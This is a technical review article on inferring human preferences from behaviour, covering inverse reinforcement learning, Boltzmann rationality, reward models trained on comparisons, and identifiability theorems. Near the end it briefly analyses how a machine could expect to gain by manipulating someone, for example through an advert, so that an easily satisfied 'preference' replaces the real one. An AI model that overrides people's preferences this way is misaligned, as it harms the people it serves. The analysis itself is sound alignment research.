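# Inferring human preferences from behaviour, and testing the inference as AI systems grow more capable

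## How actions carry information about what a person wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have studied it formally since the 1930s. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up around 2000 because they could train a machine to pursue almost any objective they could write down, but most of what people want is hard to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, repeats Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a machine by reward, does not specify which reward would get the robot to do either.

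A machine that could infer the objective from people's behaviour would avoid this difficulty. How well that works depends on how much people's behaviour shows about what they want, and on whether anyone can check the machine's inferences. Checking becomes harder as machines grow more capable than the people checking them.

### Goals, preferences, stated wishes and welfare

When someone leaves their desk and walks to the coffee machine, their goal is to get coffee. A goal is an outcome that a person is trying to bring about at the moment, while a preference is a lasting ranking, such as coffee above tea, that shows in choices across many days and places. The two can differ, since someone who prefers coffee may have tea as today's goal because of an upset stomach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative evaluations of the form "this person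 prefers X to Y", which is more than liking X.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of evidence is provided by a stated wish, such as "I'd like a tea, please". Some take it as a report from the one person with privileged access to the speaker's mind. Others take it as one more piece of behaviour, to be explained like any other. Either way, stated wishes can reveal preferences that choices cannot. For example, people have preferences about which lottery prize to win, but they don't get to choose one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, makes the related point that emergencies matter a great deal morally, but observers rarely see anyone choose in one.

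Welfare is what is good for the person, and here the gap is widest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts of welfare as material conditions, as the satisfaction of wishes, and as a state of mind such as happiness. Only the wish-based account refers to preferences in the ordinary sense, and its defenders usually want to exclude misinformed and self-defeating ones. Gabriel cautions that people want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they could have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a more everyday example: someone may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. An observer could therefore infer a person's preferences correctly and still not know what would be good for them.

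### From rewards to actions

To make a statement like "wants coffee" exact enough for calculation, researchers usually use a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone acting step by step in a world that may be partly random. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person is standing. An action is something the person can do in that state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how much the person values it. A policy specifies what the person does in each state, or how likely they are to take each action.

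Reward comes moment by moment, but people walk down corridors for the sake of what is at the end. What matters for a choice is therefore its value, the total reward that the person can expect to follow from it:

value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

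Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy of high value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the learner's task as finding the reward function that best explains a record of the states someone passed through and the actions they took. The learner already has every part of the decision process except the reward function.

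A reward function doesn't determine actions by itself, so to judge which one best explains a person's behaviour, the learner also needs a behavioural model. This is an assumption about how preferences turn into actions, including the mistakes people make. (Some papers call it a planner.) The simplest behavioural model is that people always take the best action. It is brittle because, under this assumption, a single wasted step is impossible given the person's true reward function, so the learner has to rule that function out.

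Most work uses a softer assumption, Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The parameter beta (β) measures how reliably the person picks the better options. When beta is zero, every action is equally likely, and as beta grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. The probabilities depend only on beta multiplied by the differences in value between actions, so a figure for beta has no meaning until the units of reward are fixed.

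Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann formula for a person who settles for "good enough". If all one knows is that the person's choices fall short of the best by some amount on average, the formula gives the distribution that assumes least beyond that, and a larger shortfall means a lower beta. Economists reach the same formula from a different assumption, which Rawat and Rust describe: the person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons that the observer cannot see, so the choices look random from outside. The two explanations can be interchangeable for predicting the next choice, but the difference matters to anyone planning to help. Someone who takes tea by mistake one day in ten might welcome a correction, while someone who takes it because of a bad stomach would not.

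A known weakness of the formula is that it fixes the odds between two options regardless of what else is on offer. This is separate from the systematic errors for which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. No value of beta lets the formula predict that she will reliably decline the apple in the first case and reliably take it in the second. A modeller can fix this by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but the inference then depends on the modeller having noticed that Erna sees them differently.

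### One walk to the coffee

Suppose coffee is 5 steps away, tea is 2 steps away, and each step lowers a person's utility by 1. Under hypothesis C, the person values coffee at 10 and tea at 5. Under hypothesis T, the person values coffee at 5 and tea at 10. An observer initially considers C and T equally likely, then sees the person walk to the coffee.

The value of each trip is the worth of the drink minus the steps (with no discounting). Bayes' rule then weighs each hypothesis by how probable it made the walk:

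P(C | walk) = P(walk | C) × P(C) / [P(walk | C) × P(C) + P(walk | T) × P(T)]

| | Value of coffee trip | Value of tea trip | P(walk to coffee), β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis C | 5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Hypothesis T | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.9997 |
| **Posterior for C** | | | **0.9996** | **0.64** | **0.11** |

At beta = 1, the walk makes it nearly certain that the person prefers coffee, because a tea lover would hardly ever go three extra steps for the worse drink. Much of this certainty comes from the distance. A walk to the nearby tea would have raised the probability of T only to 0.89, because a coffee lover sometimes settles for what is close.

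At beta = 0.1, the person is so erratic that one walk gives little evidence of what they want. But an observer who holds beta at 0.1 and sees ten walks to the coffee in a row assigns C a probability of about 0.997.

An observer who assumes beta = −1 believes the person tends to pick the worse option, so the same walk becomes evidence for tea. Ten walks leave this observer almost certain of T, so if the assumption is wrong, more data make the inference worse. The observers at beta = 1 and beta = −1 saw the same walks and differ only in the behavioural model they assumed.

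A false belief can make a person act as if beta were negative, regularly choosing the option they like less. A tea lover who thinks the coffee urn holds tea will walk to it every time. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the closing time will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

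### Where the idea came from, and why not simply copy

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, but they kept the technique and called it revealed preference. In its simplest version, if someone chooses X when Y was available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. McFadden (1973) modelled choices that look partly random to the observer, and Rust (1987) extended the approach to sequences of choices in which each choice affects what comes later.

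Machine learning arrived at the problem separately. Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the field, and according to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, an ambiguity that has occupied the field since. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used IRL to learn tasks from an expert when the trade-offs are hard to specify, as in driving. The methods of economics and machine learning have since converged on closely related mathematics.

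Instead of inferring what the person wants, a machine could copy the person's policy, which is called imitation learning. Rawat and Rust point out that copying has the advantage of not assuming that the person's actions are any good. It needs only enough examples of what the person did in which state. But copying works poorly when circumstances change. If the coffee is moved to 9 steps away, a machine that has learned "go to the coffee" still goes there, while a machine that has learned hypothesis C can work out that the coffee trip is now worth 1 and the tea trip still 3, and fetches tea.

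Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) saw something similar in a simulated four-legged "ant". After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, while another used a learned reward function to develop a new crawling gait. Economists also estimate rewards to predict behaviour when conditions change. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to compute what buyers would do at other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off and raise more revenue from cars, though this forecast is only as accurate as the estimated preferences.

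Inferring a reward function makes it possible to predict behaviour in new conditions, but it requires a guess about beta, which copying behaviour does not. The coffee example shows what can happen when that guess is bad.

### Choosing between two answers is also behaviour

Walking is only one of many actions that reveal preferences. Jeon and colleagues argue that a machine can read many kinds of human conduct as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, provided that it knows what the options were and what each would have meant for its own behaviour. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch has chosen between pressing it, which stops the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which lets the robot carry on as planned. The press is therefore evidence that the person prefers a standstill to the robot's planned course, and the robot can use that evidence on later occasions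 too. A shove to a robot's arm can be read in the same way. With some adjustment, so can shoes lined up by a front door, since somebody must have made the effort to arrange them.

The plainest case is a comparison. A person sees two outputs from an AI system, A and B, and picks one:

P(person picks A) = exp(β × reward of A) / [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]

The formula from the coffee example also applies when a person chooses between two answers from an AI assistant. With beta at 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking answer A if it scores one point higher than answer B. Developers use this formula to train reward models, neural networks that learn to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce outputs that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with inverse reinforcement learning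 because both treat human choices as approximately maximising an underlying reward.

Comparisons remove one source of error because the two options are on the screen, whereas an observer of a walk has to guess what else the person could have done. If the tea urn was empty and the person knew it, the walk to the coffee gives no evidence about C or T, and the posterior should stay at 0.5. Jeon and colleagues note this risk for every kind of behaviour where the observer cannot see the options. But a comparison tends to reveal less. In their example of a robot crossing a room, a choice between two routes that both reach the destination can show that the person wants the robot off the rug, but not that the person cares about the destination.

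Inferring what a person wants still depends on a model of how their behaviour relates to their preferences. A rater who wants working software might have to choose between two programs, one of which looks cleaner but contains a bug that the rater cannot see. If the rater picks the cleaner one, the choice rests on a false belief, like that of the tea lover at the mislabelled urn. A reward model trained as if the choice were sound learns to favour the bug.

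### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proofs can show what would remain ambiguous about a person's preferences even with unlimited observation. Studies of human error examine how much a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inference, and whether a learner can discover people's mistakes along with their preferences. Experiments on infants, apes, monkeys and dogs investigate whether goals can be inferred from actions without formal mathematics, and from which cues. Researchers have also given machines some of the infants' tasks, so the two can be compared directly.

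Researchers can use records of routes, phone use and clicks to test whether inferred preferences predict what people do outside the laboratory, and how well those preferences agree with what people say they want. Finding out whether acting on an inference helps anyone requires studies of assistants that learn while they act. If experimenters fix the true reward in advance, they can measure how wrong a system is and whether the error grows with capability. The hardest case is a system whose outputs its examiners can no longer easily judge, since it is unclear whether indirect tests would still expose a wrong inference.

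## Why many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer could watch a person forever and knew exactly how that person's preferences lead to actions, including mistakes. The observer would eventually learn the person's whole policy, which is the probability of every action in every state. A reward function is identifiable if this knowledge would be enough to determine it. Usually it would not be enough, and any real observer knows far less.

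A person leaves a hall every day by the left corridor, which leads to a garden. The right corridor leads to the street, and a dog lies in it. The person may want the garden or may want to avoid the dog. Let g be what the garden is worth to them, d how much they mind the dog, and 0 the worth of the street. Going left is worth g and going right is worth −d, a difference of g + d. If that sum is 10 and beta is 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts a left turn more than 99.99% of the time. The prediction is the same whether the person loves gardens (g = 10, d = 0), fears dogs (g = 0, d = 10) or is somewhere in between. However long the observer watches, they can learn only the sum from the person's walks. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the simplest form of the same puzzle, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like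 B or dislike A.

### Changes to the reward that behaviour does not reveal

The simplest such change is to add the same number to every reward. If the process goes on forever, every policy gains the same total, so their ranking doesn't change. If the process can end early, the extra reward gives the person a reason to prolong it. Similarly, for a reward model trained on comparisons, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice.

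Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. A person who never makes mistakes walks to the garden whether it is worth 10 or 1,000. Under Boltzmann rationality, larger rewards make mistakes rarer, so an observer who knows beta can work out the scale of the rewards from how often the person makes them.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns any number one likes to each state. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ then becomes:

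R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses its potential, Φ(s′), on leaving. Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that the person gets 10 for stepping from the left corridor into the garden and nothing for any other step. Now suppose that Φ is 2 in the hall, 4 in the left corridor and 0 everywhere else.

| Route | Original rewards | Original value | Shaped rewards | Shaped value |
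|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the garden | 0, then 10 | 9 | 1.6, then 6 | 7 |
| Right, to the street | 0, then 0 | 0 | −2, then 0 | −2 |

Entering the left corridor adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Leaving it subtracts 4 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the two cancel. The only remaining change is the 2 subtracted on leaving the hall, which is the same for both routes, so the left route is still better by 9. On a longer walk, the potential of every state along the way cancels in the same way, while discounting shrinks the potential of the latest state towards zero. Adding a constant is a special case in which every state has the same potential.

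The two reward functions still describe different people. One cares only about the garden, while the other also enjoys stepping into the corridor. Behaviour does not show where along the route the reward comes, so we cannot use it to tell what someone enjoys for its own sake from what they do as a means to something else.

### What unlimited observation settles

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly how far unlimited observation narrows down the reward function under the three most common behavioural models. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known beta, the compatible reward functions differ only by potential shaping and by what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If the garden is sunny half the time and rainy the other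 half, a reward of 10 for walking there in any weather fits the same behaviour as a reward of 20 in sun and 0 in rain. A result that never occurs can have any reward, because it doesn't enter the average.

The same two ambiguities remain under maximum-entropy behaviour, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational person, this person allows for their own future slips. For example, they might choose a slow direct train over a faster route with connections they could miss.

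Optimal behaviour reveals much less, because it is compatible with any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best in every state. In the hall, it shows only that g + d is greater than zero, whereas the rate of slips would have shown that g + d is 10. Even that conclusion assumes that the person sometimes takes each of several equally good options. Someone who breaks ties by habit may always turn left without caring which way they go. Occasional mistakes therefore help an observer who understands them, because their frequency shows how much the person prefers one option to another.

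Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the size of the ambiguity under maximum-entropy behaviour by counting. In a world of 10 states with 4 actions each, a reward for every state and action takes 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. That leaves 10 numbers free, one per state, and these turn out to be the values of the states. Whatever values v an observer writes down, exactly one reward function fits both them and the policy π:

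R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

If v is zero everywhere, the reward depends only on how often the person takes each action. This reward fits the walks perfectly, and it describes someone who never thinks ahead and simply likes turning left.

### Harmless in one place and harmful in another

This ambiguity does little harm to planning in the environment where the observer watched the person. Skalse and Abate show that if the person's behaviour is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy, all the compatible reward functions rank all policies in the same order there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that for maximum-entropy behaviour, they also give the same difference in value between any two policies. So even the reward function of the person who simply likes turning left ranks the policies correctly.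 If the behaviour is optimal, the compatible reward functions have the same best policies but usually rank the rest differently. This matters when a machine cannot carry out a best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

Suppose someone moves the dog to the left corridor. Going left is now worth g − d and going right is worth 0. The garden lover still goes left and the dog avoider switches to the right, each with the same near certainty as before, while someone with g and d both at 5 is equally likely to go either way. A machine that had inferred the wrong preferences would lead a dog avoider to the dog or keep a garden lover out of the garden. The left corridor never led to a dog during the observations, so the data did not constrain the reward for meeting one there.

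Skalse and Abate illustrate the same danger with a grid that has a slippery floor. A step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two neighbouring diagonals, and the observer can learn that such a step is worth 1 on average. If we fill in numbers, one reward function that fits gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for each diagonal. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for steps to the left. Once the floor dries and every step lands where intended, the first reward function favours walking right and the second favours walking left.

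They prove that if the transition rule in a new environment differs in even one state, the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour include some that rank policies in nearly opposite orders in that environment.

A change in the discount factor causes similar trouble through potential shaping. In the corridor, the gain on entering and the penalty on leaving cancelled because both used the same discount factor, 0.9. Suppose the corridor's potential is 1,000 instead of 4, and a machine plans with a discount factor of 0.89. Entering the corridor still adds 900, but the penalty of 1,000 on leaving now counts for only 890. The left route therefore gains 10 that has nothing to do with what the person wants. With a larger potential, this gain could outweigh all the rewards that do reflect what the person wants.

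These are worst cases, and the proofs do not imply that a learner would pick a reward function with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is likely to be simple and the learner favours simple ones, restricting the analysis to simple reward functions may give better guarantees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a less extreme case, a test in a toy domain with two demonstrators whose discount factors the learner did not know. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, they found a reward function that reproduced the behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks, so even in this small domain a good fit was weak evidence of a good reward function.

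### Watching the same person somewhere else

Moving the dog makes the person's behaviour harder to predict, but an observer who can watch the new walks can separate g from d. The earlier walks gave the value of g + d, and the new ones give g − d. If the person keeps turning left as reliably as before, g + d and g − d are both 10, so g is 10 and d is 0.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum-entropy behaviour. Observing behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, is typically enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant. The reward has to stay the same, the observer has to know both environments and both discount factors, and the environments have to differ in the right way. Repainting the corridors, for example, would only reveal g + d again. The two policies together give one equation for each state and action, with the values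 of the states in each environment as the unknowns. The environments differ in the right way if these equations leave only a constant undetermined.

Environments that barely meet this condition are of little use in practice. Suppose the dog moves to the left corridor on only 1% of days, and the person has to choose before seeing where it is. The new walks reveal g + 0.98d. Subtracting this from g + d leaves 0.02d, so an error of 0.1 in that difference becomes an error of 5 in d. Small errors are hard to avoid because the person may rarely choose one of the options. With a gap of 10 between them, the person turns right about once in 22,000 walks. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of their result depends on how well behaved the equations are.

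An observer can learn more about a person's preferences by choosing the environments in which the person acts. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh treat reward functions that differ only by an added constant or a change of scale as equivalent, and ask how many experiments are needed to resolve the remaining ambiguity. If the observer can use any environment, that number grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. Few people would let an observer change their surroundings so freely, but the paper also gives a method for choosing from a limited set of environments.

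Watching two people who want the same things but differ in patience can also help identify their preferences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this case and one with three people in three environments. But the observer has to know how patient each person is, and the learner in the 2024 experiment did not know this.

Restricting what the reward function can depend on sometimes makes it possible to identify it from a single environment. Cao and colleagues show that if rewards depend only on the state and not on the action, a deterministic environment identifies them up to a constant exactly when a chain of choices links all its states. Two states are linked if someone could reach either from the same starting point by acting differently. The condition fails for a person whose life strictly alternates between mornings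 and evenings. Adding c to the reward of every morning and subtracting c/γ from that of every evening does not change what the person does, so watching them cannot show which they enjoy more.

A known deadline can help too, because people plan differently with ten steps left than with two. The observer needs to watch many runs up to the deadline, know what the final state is worth to the person, and assume that the other rewards stay constant over time.

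### Keeping every explanation, or choosing one

When no second environment is available, the observer can report every reward function that fits the behaviour. In the corridor, this would be every combination of g and d that adds up to 10. A machine with that set could work out that the functions agree while the dog stays where it is and disagree once the dog moves, so that would be a good time to ask the person. Shehab and colleagues describe a recent shift in research towards learning such sets.

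In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build the set of possible reward functions from several people performing a task imperfectly. For each person, the researcher states how far their total reward might fall short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the set only if, under it, nobody falls short by more than the stated amount. Adding people can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if a new person goes where nobody went before and their stated shortfall is small enough.

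This avoids assuming a formula for how people err, but if a declared shortfall is too small, the set may exclude the true reward function. The set also always contains some useless reward functions, such as one that gives every state and action the same reward. Nobody can fall short under that function, so no demonstration can exclude it. Kim and colleagues therefore need further rules for choosing a reward function from the set to train a machine.

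Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may vary over time, and choose the simplest reward function that fits the behaviour, either the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features to describe it. This is sensible if people's wants are fairly stable, but it would not distinguish the two explanations in the corridor example, because "wants the garden" and "avoids the dog" each use one feature.

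Economists have long handled the problem by fixing a normalisation, a convention for choosing one of the compatible reward functions. They usually give some reference action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this with a method called GenPQR, which lets the researcher fix the reward of one action, of a different action in each state, or of an average over actions. GenPQR first trains a classifier to predict how often the person takes each action, then uses regression to solve an equation for the long-run value of each action, and finally computes the reward from those values. In experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on having plenty of data for one reference action.

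Adopting a convention makes the answer unique, but the answer can depend on which convention is chosen. If the right corridor is assigned a reward of 0, the left one gets 10, and the person appears to be going to the garden. If the left corridor is assigned 0, the right one gets −10, and the person appears to be avoiding the dog. Both sets of rewards fit the same walks, but they lead to opposite advice when the dog moves.

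GenPQR can also use data to set its normalisation. If separate records show the outcomes for people in each state, such as patients who received standard care, the average outcome can stand in for the average reward. In a simulated test with 20 possible actions, using such records gave better results than methods that relied on a reference action and behaviour alone. Unlike a convention, the records add new information, provided that the recorded outcome is what the person was trying to achieve. Survival rates, for example, would not fully reflect the aims of a doctor who also cares about patients' comfort.

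### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes another source of evidence. Most people have never had a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict it from the fact that people want to stay healthy. Behaviour alone will always leave such gaps, and they matter more as machines become able to affect more outcomes. A system that picks the next song needs to know only about songs, while a highly capable one may need to know how people would feel about catastrophes that have never happened.

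The proposal is to treat many values as means to others. A person called Miriam gets a flu shot because she believes it lowers her risk of flu, so an observer who sees her get one can infer that she wants to avoid flu. In the formula that de Font-Reaulx suggests, the value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over other outcomes x

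In its simple form, the impact of the shot is the drop in flu risk Miriam expects from it, multiplied by how much she prefers being well to having flu. Suppose the observer has worked out that the shot is worth 1 to her, and that she thinks it lowers her risk from 20% to 10%. If she values the shot only for lowering her flu risk, avoiding flu must be worth 10 to her. If half of the shot's worth comes from the satisfaction of protecting others, avoiding flu is worth only 5. If she instead thinks the shot lowers her risk by only 5 percentage points, and values it only for that, avoiding flu is worth 20.

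The formula has the same ambiguity as the shaped corridor, where behaviour did not show which part of the route was rewarding. De Font-Reaulx resolves it for Miriam by assuming that vaccination has no value in itself. This assumption is plausible for flu shots but riskier for work or prayer, which some people value for their own sake and others for what they lead to.

The method does add information when the observer learns about the person's beliefs or other values independently. If the person in the hall also crosses the road to avoid other people's dogs, that is good evidence for a large d. But this evidence comes from a second environment, so it helps for the same reason that moving the dog does. The structure of values lets the observer apply such evidence to situations that nobody has observed. When the observer has only a general idea of what people believe and want, as with the scorpion,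 the inference depends on that prior knowledge. It is then likely to work for widely shared wants, such as staying alive, and less well for wants specific to one person.

All of this depends on using the person's own beliefs about cause and effect. As with the walk to the closed café, an observer who overlooks a false belief will infer the wrong values. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they believe it is harmless, and leaves open whether a machine that understands this should help them smoke.

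## Inferring the preferences of people who make mistakes

The results so far assumed an observer who knows how a person errs and can allow for it. Nobody knows this about real people, who forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge how long a task will take. An observer who does not know in advance which actions are mistakes has to infer the mistakes along with the preferences.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) sets aside the practical difficulties by assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. The observer can predict the person perfectly, but Christiano argues that nobody knows how to infer from the table what the person wants. Researchers usually judge models by how well they predict, which doesn't help here because every explanation that fits the table predicts equally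 well. A machine could copy the table, but to do better than the person it has to count some of the person's actions as mistakes.

### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They treat a behavioural model, which they call a planner, as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a pair (p, R) for which:

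p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a behavioural model p, mapping reward functions to policies, under which someone with reward function R follows π. To prove this, let p return π for every reward function. Someone who always walks to the coffee may therefore love coffee, or may want tea or something unrelated to drinks and be bad at getting it.

Moving the dog separated the garden lover from the dog avoider because the observer knew how each of them made decisions. Moving the dog doesn't help here, because p can also return whatever the person does afterward.

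Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any policy but that nobody would accept. A person's policy might be, for example, to drink coffee every morning and tea every afternoon.

| Explanation | How the person chooses | Reward for what they do | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows the same routine whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
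| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

If the indifferent explanation is right, a machine has no reason to do anything for this person. If the greedy one is right, the person never makes a mistake, so the machine would protect every habit, including walks to a café that has closed. If the anti-greedy one is right, the person hates everything they do, so the machine should take away their morning coffee and afternoon tea.

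The machine cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the machine cannot rule out that reward function.

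### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Theorems of this kind usually matter little in practice, because learners favour simple explanations over contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simplicity does not rule out the three absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

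Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is 10,000 characters long. Applying p to R turns any explanation (p, R) into the policy, and the instruction to do this might take another 50 characters. No explanation can therefore be shorter than 9,950 characters, because it would then give a program for the policy shorter than 10,000. Each absurd explanation needs only the policy and a short addition, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else". If that addition also takes 50 characters, the absurd explanations are at most 10,050 characters long, which is within 100 characters of the shortest possible explanation.

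This leaves open whether the sensible explanation is just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer, because it has to include information that the policy does not, namely which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of that bias for every product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

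A fourth explanation causes trouble even if the conjecture is false. It reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and assumes that the person pursues the reverse of their rewards. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Writing them down takes only a few extra characters, so this explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one, however simple that is.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language that abbreviates the sensible explanation to "0", that explanation would be the simplest of all. Switching languages changes a program's length by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. This is a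 gap in the proof, but it doesn't make preferences much easier to infer, because designing a language in which human preferences and biases have a short description would require knowing a great deal about them already.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent explanation, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd explanations, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

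### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their conclusion to Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes, and often agree. When someone pushes a door marked "pull", hardly anyone concludes that they wanted to stay outside. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. A system might learn these assumptions from human judgements about what is a mistake. It would have to assume that those judgements are mostly sincere and correct, since otherwise it could explain them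 away like any other behaviour. That is still a normative assumption, but most people would readily accept it. A harder problem is that the judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which the order of the questions changed people's answers.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently and Alice calls, so the stronger hand will take the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The rewards in this hand are exactly opposite under the two motives. An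 observer who could see that her decision used only the cards, or only Bob's manner, could tell which motive she had, provided the observer knew what the different parts of her thinking represented.

The choice of explanation matters most when a machine can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advert makes someone buy a product. A machine that assumes people always act rationally must conclude that the person wants the product whenever such an advert is showing. Without that assumption, it could conclude that the person's preferences haven't changed and the advert has overridden them. Both explanations fit the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can expect to gain by overriding someone's behaviour even if it considers the first explanation very unlikely, as long as the new "preference" is easy enough to satisfy.

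### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a behavioural model, usually Boltzmann rationality, and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model do no harm, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can tolerate none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still ranks all policies correctly if its only error is the value of beta, because assuming a beta twice as large as the true one just halves every inferred reward. This holds for any positive beta, but not if the person is careful in some situations and careless in others. The learner would then still find the best policies, as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, but it might rank the remaining policies wrongly.

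These results require the ranking or the best policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the ranking. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

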